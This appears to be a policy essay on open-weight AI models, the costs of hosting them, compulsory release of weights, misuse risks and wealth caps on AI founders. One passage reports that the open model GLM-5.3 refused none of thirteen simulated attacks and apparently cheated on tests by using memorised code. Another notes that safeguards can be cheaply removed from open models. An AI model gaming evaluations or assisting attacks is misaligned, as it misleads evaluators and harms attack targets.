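Three years ago, a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20. Similar performance now costs about $0.40, according to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models, especially Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, whose sharp price cuts in 2024 forced others to respond. Chips and software also became more efficient over the same period, and closed developers were competing with one another. Mozilla's explanation is plausible, but nobody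 has convincingly separated these causes.

Hosting companies enter the market quickly. By the time Willison wrote about Kimi K3's release, seven providers were offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same $3 per million input tokens, so more sellers did not immediately start a price war. Moonshot then priced the better K3.1 Pro a third lower, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

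Low prices have drawn customers to open-weight models. On Vercel, a developer platform, these models' share of tokens rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% by September 2026, but they accounted for only about 23% of spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. These shares imply that customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models. On OpenRouter, developers of closed models received 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025.

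Vercel and OpenRouter mostly serve software developers, who can change models easily, so the whole market has probably moved less. The pattern is still plausible, because open models compete hard for routine work that several models do well enough, and much less for work where customers will pay extra for the best model. A company with the best model can therefore lose most of the market by volume and still collect most of the revenue.

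### Weights without chips

The main objection to openness is that developers need more than weights. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even very open AI systems leave a few large companies in control of compute, data, skilled labour and development tools, and that those companies can benefit from what outsiders build.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles to open-source AI at each stage of a model's life. Training a model from scratch takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Making it useful then takes user feedback, which each company keeps to itself, so popular products improve faster. Running it for many people costs money every day, unlike ordinary software, which a user can copy onto a laptop and run without ongoing expense. Closed developers also have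 better distribution, since Google can put its model into its search engine and Microsoft can put one into Office.

Download figures suggest that a developer's money affects how widely its model is used, even among open models. In January 2026, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 170,000 for OLMo 3, a similar model from a non-profit institute. Llama's fame may account for some of the difference. There are exceptions, such as a non-profit's model for matching sounds to text, which had 14 million monthly downloads.

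Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that openness may fail to disperse power if the best closed models keep or extend their lead over open ones, or if using or profiting from open models depends on access to capital. They would prefer journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over their data.

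Closed models keep a lead of only a few months, and it has not clearly grown. Access to hardware is the more serious problem, because a release mandate could end the lead on public models without giving anyone chips. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Both gaps are larger than the one between the best open and closed models.

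Supporters of open models reply that people and small businesses without the hardware to run a model can rent access to it from a hosting company. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, customers could use it the same day through seven platforms, including Together AI and Groq, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If one host raises its prices or closes a customer's account, another can supply the same model. With a closed model, the customer would have to change models too, and might lose work that depended on the old one.

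Tan and colleagues think this reply confuses what is available now with what will last, since commercial hosts can withdraw a service and developers can tighten their licences. They are right about the risk, but a customer is still much safer with several competing hosts than with one developer. The reply is less convincing about the power of whoever controls the chips. Ownership of AI chips is so concentrated that many hosts may depend on the same few companies, and a government could give orders to all of those companies.

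### What running a large open model costs

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the whole model takes up 816 gigabytes, which is why Meta could run it on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) lists that machine's lowest price as $22,299. The 2025 equivalent cost $9,499, before a memory shortage raised prices.

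A university or a state would need servers that many people can use at once. The estimates below assume that each has one server for every 15,000 people, and that a server has eight data-centre chips, costs $500,000 and uses 15 kilowatts including cooling. They also assume that the two Macs together use 500 watts, that all the machines run continuously for four years, that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and that an engineer costs $150,000 a year.

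| | Household of four | University of 30,000 | State of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two Mac Studios | Two servers | 67 servers |
| Purchase price | $44,600 | $1 million | $33.5 million |
| Purchase price per year of use | $11,150 | $250,000 | $8.4 million |
| Electricity per year | $660 | $40,000 | $1.3 million |
| Engineers per year | None | $300,000 (two) | $4.5 million (30) |
| Total per year | $11,800 | $590,000 | $14.2 million |
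| Total per person per year | $2,950 | $20 | $14 |

Owning the Macs makes sense for the household only if it values privacy or independence very highly. It could buy two million output tokens a month from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model, for $240 a year. Owning the Macs would cost nearly fifty times as much, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on them, since it takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed.

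The university is in a much better position. If each server produced 5,000 tokens a second across all its users (another assumption), the two servers would produce 864 million tokens a day, or about 29,000 per person. That would be plenty for conversation but not enough to give everyone a team of agents. Renting the same output at $10 per million tokens would cost $3.15 million a year, so buying the servers would be cheaper if the university used more than about a fifth of their capacity.

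The state could offer the same service for less per person per year than the price of one month's chatbot subscription. Its 67 servers would contain 536 chips, slightly more than the 512 that South Korea is supplying for a population 52 times as large. Servers could easily cost twice the assumed price, but the state's annual bill would still be under $23 million. A small country can therefore afford to run a large open model, though not to develop a competitor to the best closed ones. The state would still have to check whether Meta's licence treated it as a hosting business.

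### Public AI

Tan and colleagues propose public AI as the missing complement to open weights. Public money would pay for running and improving models as well as training them, and publicly accountable institutions, such as universities, national laboratories, non-profits and governments, would host them. Private companies would make commitments on openness and safety, either voluntarily or by law.

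Some programs already provide the computing power needed to run, study or build AI models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, uses donated compute in several countries to offer free access to public models such as Switzerland's Apertus. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study the inner workings of large open-weight models without owning the hardware. The EU funds 19 "AI Factories" that give start-ups and small firms free use of chips, according to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*. Tilde, a Latvian company, has published a 30-billion-parameter language model with the help of such infrastructure.

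The largest current European project of this kind is OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 institutions are developing fully open models. It has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. The imaginary firm's million chips would supply 10 million in ten hours. Tan and colleagues admit that the project's models are still unremarkable compared with the leading open-weight families, and that Europe spread its public compute over too many efforts for any to reach the frontier.

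Public money has achieved more in narrower fields. The non-profit LAION used public supercomputers to train models that connect images with text, and people have downloaded them more than 60 million times. Together with the costs above, this suggests that governments would get more from hosting good open models and training specialised ones than from trying to match the largest developers. They would then depend on others to publish the general models, and a release mandate could ensure that those developers do.

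Critics expect public AI to be slow, inefficient and open to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues point to GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as public projects that worked. A state-run model could also concentrate power in the government, because if everyone used it, officials could monitor their questions or change the answers. That risk would be lower if several independent institutions hosted the model, and open weights would let outsiders run the original and compare its answers with those from the public service.

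People who favour openness disagree about whether to require it. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a tension between mandatory and conditional openness, which they found in a workshop they ran for researchers, companies and civil society groups. They also argue that control over compute and development tools lets a small group shape the field even when the models are open.

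### What the imaginary firm would lose

A law could require the imaginary firm to publish the weights of its public model at launch but let it keep the weights of its internal model private. Meta has voluntarily done something similar. It published Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But Muse Wonder is a product, unlike the imaginary firm's internal model, which nobody outside the firm can use.

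The firm would lose a lot of money. Suppose it spends $40 billion of its $100 billion in annual sales on running the model, leaving $60 billion for research, other costs and profit. If rival hosts pushed the price down to 25% above running costs, the same usage would bring in $50 billion and leave only $10 billion. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because rivals would need enough chips to serve the firm's customers and, as with Kimi K3, might not undercut it immediately.

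It would also lose its power to dictate terms to those customers. If it cut off a newspaper or a trade union that annoyed the founder, another host could take over. This would benefit people whose main worry is dependence on a single supplier.

The founder would still control the firm, its chips and its internal model. Losing customers would even free some chips for internal work. If 400,000 chips had been serving customers and half of that business moved to rivals, 200,000 would be freed. At 20 agents per chip, those could run four million more agents, although the firm would have less income to pay for running them.

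The firm could also recover much of its advantage by launching its models later. If every developer responded to the mandate by keeping new models internal for another four months, the gap between the firm's internal model and the best open weights would return from six months to ten. People who rely on open weights would be no better off than before the mandate, and paying customers would go from six months behind to ten.

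## The risks and costs of compulsory release

If a law made the imaginary firm publish its weights, a trade union could run the model without anyone's permission, but so could a criminal gang or a foreign army. Rivals could also sell the model without having paid to train it. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to show that the benefit of dispersing power outweighs the added misuse, the weaker incentives to train models and some help to hostile states.

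### Misuse after release

A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for other people's copies, and nobody can recall those copies. Safeguards trained into the model give little lasting protection. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that removing them from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Developers that publish voluntarily can hold back a model that worries them, but a mandate would take away that choice unless it included an exemption.

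The clearest evidence of dangerous capability concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities and much weaker safeguards, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which published that analysis, competes with Z.ai, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

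Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the thirteen simulated attacks that the security company Irregular asked it to carry out, and completed three of them at least once. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may be worse at finding flaws in code it has never seen.

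Attackers use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026, which press reports linked to an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Those reports do not show that the attacker would have failed without it. Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused its requests.

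If the developer of Mythos Preview had been required to publish it at launch, the defenders who worked with it would have had no head start. A six-month delay before publication would have given them a slightly longer head start than they actually got.

The evidence on biology is much less alarming, but also older. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, so the trial is a fair guide to how much a released model of that generation could have helped a novice. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful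 than any single AI model.

Those percentages represent nine people in total, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. The trial rules out a very large benefit to novices from those models. But it included no trained biologists and no model from 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It may overstate the danger in one respect, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

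Developers' own release decisions in 2026 are weaker evidence. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it predicted harm. A comparable open model soon appeared, which supports Anthropic's forecast about proliferation more than its forecast about damage. Thinking Machines, an American developer, chose to publish the weights of its model Inkling. Its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that staff and four outside organisations tested the model, and that staff also trained versions to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

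That is a sensible question for a single developer to ask, since withholding Inkling would not have removed stronger models from the internet. But the answer depends on what others have already published. After GLM-5.3, a developer could pass the test with a far more capable hacking model than before. Many releases could also pass because each adds only a little risk, even if together they add a lot.

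### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general argument against spreading powerful technology freely. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one more through luck than careful policy.

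Nuclear weapons are the main example. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough, so any science student could have destroyed a city. Governments could have tried to suppress the physics or confiscate the materials, but the secret would have leaked and people would have hidden batteries.

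Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

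A release mandate gives more people access to a capability, which makes it more likely to reach someone who would use it to do great harm. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. The 50,000 employees of a few AI developers would probably include no such person, since the expected number is 0.005, but the world's eight billion people would include about 800.

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which in the worst cases would mean monitoring everyone in real time. A government could easily use that system to disempower its citizens permanently, which is the outcome release mandates are meant to prevent. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that individuals don't need their own machines. Providing a closed AI model through monitored accounts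 is the same kind of arrangement.

### Open defences as a reply

Vitalik Buterin accepts that more and more people may become able to cause catastrophic harm. But in *Balance of Power*, he argues for building defensive technologies as fast as offensive ones and making them available to everyone, so that people can protect themselves and have less reason to give someone else power in exchange for protection.

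An earlier essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Cheap pocket testers detect the virus in the air, anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine, and the outbreak ends within two months because about 60% of people voluntarily wear masks or stay at home when their testers indicate they should. Buterin adds that central authorities can be a danger too. He considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects any safety law to exempt them.

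An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, objects that defenders must be able to stop every cheap and devastating weapon, while an attacker needs only one that nobody can stop. Cryptography favours the defender, but other fields may not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that biology favours the attacker. An AI model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

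The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that these defences could take decades, while superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. He would start with legal liability for harm, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, approved their operation every week. This concedes part of Bostrom's case, but the bodies would have a much narrower power than a surveillance state, since they could pause all industrial chips at once but could not single anyone out.

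The defensive strategy looks stronger for software, where a patch can reach millions of computers in days, than for biology. But a general-purpose model comes as one file, so a developer can publish its hacking skills without its biology knowledge only by leaving that knowledge out of training. Thinking Machines cites early evidence that removing dangerous documents from the training data makes a model worse at harmful tasks without reducing its other abilities. A capable enough model might still infer the missing information. If filtering proves reliable, legislators could require developers to publish a filtered version, which would greatly reduce the conflict between openness and safety.

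### Who would pay to train the models

Patents are the usual legal way to get inventors to share their work. An inventor publishes the invention and in return can stop others from using it, generally for up to 20 years from filing. Inventors who don't want to publish can keep the invention secret instead. A release mandate would remove that option. Twenty years of exclusivity would also be far too long for a model that may lead the market for a few months.

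Under a delayed mandate, the developer first profits from secrecy and then publishes. A law closer to patents would instead make it publish at once but ban rivals from selling the model for a time. Researchers could study the model immediately, but so could attackers, and hosting companies abroad might ignore the ban.

Some developers already manage to give models away. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights and offers customisation on its own platform, Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company also kept costs down by training partly on data from other open models, including one of Moonshot's. Openness can therefore reduce the cost of developing new models as well as the profit from existing ones. Chinese developers have lost a lot of money on open models, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that state-owned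 shareholders and subsidised compute help keep them in business. It is not clear that either approach would pay for the most expensive models of a firm whose main business is selling access.

Suppose the imaginary firm spends $35 billion developing a model. At launch, sales exceed running costs by $5 billion a month, and this margin shrinks by 10% a month as newer models appear. Ignoring interest, the firm earns $5 billion / 0.1 = $50 billion over the model's life, for a profit of $15 billion.

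Suppose also that publishing the weights cuts the margin to a sixth of what it would have been, as in the earlier example of rival hosts. With a delay of *d* months, the firm earns 50 × (1 − 0.9^*d*) billion dollars before release and 50 × 0.9^*d* / 6 billion dollars afterwards. The last column shows the case where free alternatives catch up with the model four months after launch.

| Delay | Earned before release | Earned after release | Profit or loss | When free alternatives match the model |
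|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8.3 billion | −$26.7 billion | Four months after its release |
| 6 months | $23.4 billion | $4.4 billion | −$7.1 billion | Two months before its release |
| 24 months | $46.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $11.7 billion | 20 months before its release |
| Never released | $50.0 billion | – | $15.0 billion | – |

A 24-month delay would protect most of the firm's profit but give the public a model that had been out of date for well over a year. The firm would break even with a delay of about ten months, which is also too late for the release to be much use. If the model had cost $25 billion, a six-month delay would leave a small profit, so the result depends heavily on the model's cost, which outsiders rarely know.

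The comparison would change if free alternatives were further behind. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. With that lag, a model released after six months would be a month ahead of anything else the public could download.

A government could also pay developers for publishing early. In this example, covering the loss from a six-month delay would cost $7.1 billion, and restoring the firm's whole profit would cost $22.1 billion. Both are far less than the $65 billion a year that subscriptions for every American adult would cost. But the government might have to pay for several models a year, and officials would gain a say over which ones were worth training.

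### What rival states would gain

A legislature can give its citizens the right to download a model's weights, but it has no practical way to keep people in other countries from downloading them too. If the United States required developers to publish weights at launch, the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models would disappear for models on sale. Chinese developers could start from the best American public model and keep their own improvements secret. They would also use fewer of their scarce chips on training.

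Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build better models than America's and use them for lasting military superiority or much deeper repression. In its July 2026 statement of this view, Anthropic also points out that the most dangerous model may be one that such a government trains in secret. An American mandate to release models would not bring that model into the open and could help the authoritarian government build it.

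But keeping American models closed also has a downside. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of the tokens American users requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren finds the congressional report vague about the security risks of Chinese models, and thinks the bigger danger is that American laboratories lose to much cheaper rivals that are good enough. A mandate would quickly produce strong American open models, and the firms and allied countries that now rely on Chinese ones could switch.

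A state gains influence when the world builds on its models, and gains military advantage from models that nobody else has. Whether compulsory release is worth the loss of the lead depends on which of these matters more. For a government that cares mainly about military advantage, compulsory release at launch does more harm than good unless its rivals also release their models. An agreement for all sides to do so would be hard to verify, because each could secretly keep a better model.

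### The American dispute of 2026

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, suggested in August 2025 that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them. The mood changed in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered adding several of them to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence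 to use their models.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the letter against restrictions. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei also opposed a ban, arguing that it would bind law-abiding American businesses and leave attackers free to download what they liked. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

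The US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers this exemption indefensible, because a model is no less likely to misbehave when its developer plans to publish the weights. MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests and enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies. This would keep most businesses from using a banned model but would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that enforcing the ban outside the United States would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

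By November the debate had shifted to narrower measures. The congressional report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials had not yet imposed restrictions, and that it was unclear whether the disclosure plan had much support.

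Just Security criticises a proposal to restrict American developers' open-weight releases as another use of coercion when the United States needs a positive strategy. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Beijing was also weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it imposed them, users everywhere could lose their main source of strong free models, which would strengthen the case for compulsory release.

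Compulsory publication could also weaken the export controls that Washington used against Anthropic in June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the rules exempt widely disseminated software. A model that its developer had to publish might therefore be exempt. This would ease the developer's legal position, but the government would lose a means of keeping the model from a rival.

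### Releasing a model in stages

Some writers look for a position between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Thinking Machines proposes widening access as evidence accumulates, through steps such as these:

1. A small group of trusted defenders uses the model through the developer's servers, finds weaknesses in important systems and repairs them.
2. The public gets access on the same servers, and the developer watches for misuse.
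3. Users fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, while the weights stay with the developer. Vetted defenders could do this earlier to build protective tools.
4. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings.
5. Anyone may download the weights.

The order is flexible, and a model might never reach the last step. At each point the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer can still revoke access at any step before publication. A model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe enough later, once defenders have patched the systems it could attack.

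The Centre for Future Generations suggests another possible stopping point, where only verified users could obtain the weights of some advanced models, and only for approved purposes. Universities and rival firms could then hold a copy that the developer couldn't switch off. But any of them could leak it, and the risk would grow with every new holder.

Thinking Machines admits that it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. The proposal is a reasonable safety policy but a poor check on the developer's power, because it leaves these decisions to the developer, and a firm that wanted to keep its lead could always ask for more evidence.

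A legislature could give the decision to an independent regulator and set deadlines. The firm in the example above might have to give vetted outsiders monitored access to a new model as soon as its own staff began using it, open it to the public three months later and publish the weights after nine months. The regulator could stop the process only if it published its reasons and reviewed them every few months. The firm would lose a little over $1 billion if the nine months were counted from the public launch, and more if they were counted from the first internal use.

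Such a law would cover the firm's internal model, so selected outsiders would at least learn what the founder had and could prepare for it. But the firm would still run the servers until the last stage, and the most powerful models would stay on those servers if the regulator judged them too dangerous to publish.

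## Wealth caps: the arguments and the arithmetic

Under release rules, the imaginary firm might lose some customers, but its founder could still be one of the richest people alive. A wealth cap would take most of the founder's fortune without regulating the model. Supporters expect this to disperse power because a fortune can pay for chips, newspapers and election campaigns long after rivals have caught up with the technology that produced it.

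### What counts as a cap

People sometimes call any heavy tax on the rich a cap, but the measures below work differently. The founder in the table owns $200 billion in shares.

| Measure | Example | What the founder would pay | Could the fortune keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth cap | Nobody may own more than $100 million | $199.9 billion at once, then every further gain | No |
| Annual wealth tax | 5% of the fortune every year | $10 billion in the first year | Yes, if it earns more than about 5.3% a year |
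| One-time levy | 5% of the fortune, once | $10 billion | Yes |
| Inheritance limit | No heir may receive more than $5 million | Nothing while the founder lives | Yes, until the founder dies |
| Limit on investor returns | Investors may take out at most 100 times what they put in | Nothing until an investment reaches the limit | Yes, through other investments |

American politicians are mostly debating wealth taxes. The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, would tax the wealth of people worth $1 billion or more at 5% a year, Fortune (2026) reports. Californians voted in November 2026 on a one-time 5% tax.

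The Sanders–Khanna tax would raise an estimated $4.4 trillion in its first decade, according to Fortune. At 5% a year, that requires an average of $8.8 trillion in taxable wealth, so the estimate depends on billionaires staying very rich. A cap would collect most of its money in the first year. It is therefore a poor way to fund a permanent programme, such as a monthly AI allowance, unless the state keeps the assets it takes and spends only the income from them.

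### From Huey Long to the Wealth Ceiling Project

The idea of limiting riches is very old. *Introducing the Philosophy of Limitarianism* notes that past thinkers often argued from virtue, while recent ones try to avoid judging rich people's character. Politicians began proposing specific limits during the Great Depression.

In 1934 Senator Huey Long of Louisiana launched Share Our Wealth, a campaign to limit personal fortunes to $50 million (about $1.2 billion in today's money) and annual incomes to $1 million. Every family would receive around $5,000 towards a home and other basics. Long later favoured limiting fortunes to a few million dollars, but he was assassinated in 1935 before any of this came close to becoming law.

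President Franklin Roosevelt proposed limiting income instead of wealth. In April 1942 he told Congress that no American should have more than $25,000 a year (about $500,000 today) after tax during the war. When Congress would not pass such a limit, he applied it to salaries by executive order in October, but not to investment income. Congress repealed the order the following spring, though the top rate of income tax still reached 94% in 1944.

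In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), the French economist Thomas Piketty suggests an annual tax of 5% on fortunes of ten times average wealth, rising to 10% at a hundred times, 60% at a thousand times and 90% at ten thousand times. If the average person owns €200,000, the 90% rate applies at €2 billion. This is formally a tax, but it would work much like a cap, because a fortune taxed at 90% would have to grow tenfold every year to keep its size.

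The Wealth Ceiling Project, an American campaign, wants a federal cap of $100 million per household, enforced by a 100% tax on everything above it. It considers $30 million enough for a luxurious life, including two very nice houses and the children's college fees. It argues that people use money beyond that level to acquire power, for instance by funding campaigns or buying media companies.

### Robeyns's limitarianism

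The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the word "limitarianism" in a paper begun in 2012. In *Having Too Much* (2023), she argues that nobody should have more resources than they need for a fully flourishing life. She does not argue that being rich is bad in itself, and limitarianism would not require redistribution if nobody had urgent needs and money could not buy political influence.

Her democratic argument draws on another philosopher, Thomas Christiano, who describes four ways of turning money into political power. Donors fund politicians, who then feel indebted to them. Donors also affect whom voters can choose, because candidates who cannot attract donors may never reach the ballot. Rich people can shape opinion by buying media outlets or paying for lobbyists, think tanks and research. Finally, people whose wealth is in large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government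 adopts rules they dislike.

Rich people are also more likely to spend money on politics, because they give up little by doing so. A nurse who donates $1,000 may have to cancel a holiday, whereas a billionaire who donates $10 million can still afford everything a good life requires.

The argument from unmet needs requires at least one of three conditions: extreme poverty, other serious deprivation (such as homelessness or untreated mental illness), or urgent collective problems such as climate change. Governments must also be able to ease these problems by spending money. Robeyns gives surplus money no moral weight because it does not help its owner to flourish, and she would spend it on these needs. Her argument is less demanding than Peter Singer's argument for giving to the poor, which on a common reading also applies to money for piano lessons and holidays.

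The riches line is the level at which extra money stops contributing to flourishing. To find it, a society would decide what a full but not excessive life includes and work out the cost. Robeyns suggests that in Europe or North America such a life would include the means to travel a few hundred miles, but not a private jet. Her illustrative figure for the line is €200,000 a year. She counts a household's assets as the annual income they would provide if exchanged for a lifetime annuity. She also adjusts for taxes, household size and the extra costs of disability.

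Robeyns's early work set the legal limit on wealth at the "riches line", the amount above which a person counts as rich. *Why Limitarianism?* (Robeyns 2023) separates the two, because the amount that endangers democracy may differ from the amount that makes a person rich. *Limitarianism* (Robeyns 2024) puts the political limit at roughly €10 million per person for a country like the Netherlands, which has universal health care and a basic pension. That figure balances harm to democracy and the environment against people's incentives to work and innovate. She leaves a lower, ethical limit to each person's conscience. Utrecht University's *What is limitarianism?* reports that she estimates this limit at €1 million.

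The political limit would allow people to be rich by her own definition. At a 4% return, €10 million would provide about €505,000 a year for 40 years, while an income of €200,000 a year for the same period would require just under €4 million.

Robeyns (2025), in *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, calls the limit a "regulative ideal", meaning something worth pursuing even if no society fully achieves it. She rejects the charge that it amounts to communism, since a limitarian society could keep markets and private property, though it might have to restrict the pursuit of profit.

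### Does protecting democracy require a cap?

The democratic argument is the more relevant one for people worried about concentrated power. It justifies a cap only if money buys political power, milder rules cannot prevent this, a cap would make influence more equal, and the benefits outweigh the economic cost. Critics have challenged each of these claims.

**Money and political power.** EconoFact cites studies suggesting that wealthy Americans can tilt tax and other policies in their favour. Brouwer and Robeyns, in *The Empirical Premises of Economic Limitarianism*, also find strong support in social science for the reasons behind limitarianism. The law professor John McGinnis disputes the remedy, arguing in *Stop muzzling the 1%* (2026) that democracy needs clearer rules on corruption, stronger parties and more trust in voters' ability to judge influence that happens in the open. His argument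 is reasonable for political advertising, which voters can see, but much less convincing for private conversations with ministers.

*Plutocratic Democracy* (2026) describes a deeper dependence, in which politicians rely on the very rich for infrastructure, expertise and communications. The owner of a leading AI developer is unusually well placed to supply all three. The paper also says that the very rich want to govern as well as to influence those who do. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) argues that wealth also gives people power outside politics, because the rich can pay others to carry out their wishes.

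**Milder rules.** If the problem is that wealth gives people political influence, a government could try to limit that influence and let them keep the wealth. It could limit campaign spending, fund public broadcasting or tighten lobbying rules. Robeyns also discusses a proposal by Dean Machin to let the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on their excess wealth and losing some political rights.

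Robeyns supports some of these reforms but doubts they would be enough. A billionaire who gave up the right to vote could still fund a think tank or call an official, and rich people meet influential people at expensive schools and clubs. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* similarly concludes that formal constraints cannot secure equal opportunities for political influence while some people are excessively wealthy.

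That is probably right about perfect equality, but campaign rules could still remove a large part of the problem at a much lower cost. A better reason to doubt campaign rules is that they are hard to pass. EconoFact notes that repeated attempts in recent decades to limit large political donations in the United States have failed. Federal law limits gifts made directly to candidates, but not independent spending on their behalf. This objection is even stronger against wealth caps, because a legislature too dependent on donors to restrict their donations is even less likely to confiscate their fortunes.

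Nobody can show that someone with €9.9 million is harmless and someone with €10.1 million is a danger to democracy. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, quotes Robeyns as saying that it doesn't matter whether her ten million is in euros, dollars or pounds. A philosophical argument can leave the currency open, but a tax office would need an exact amount to enforce the cap.

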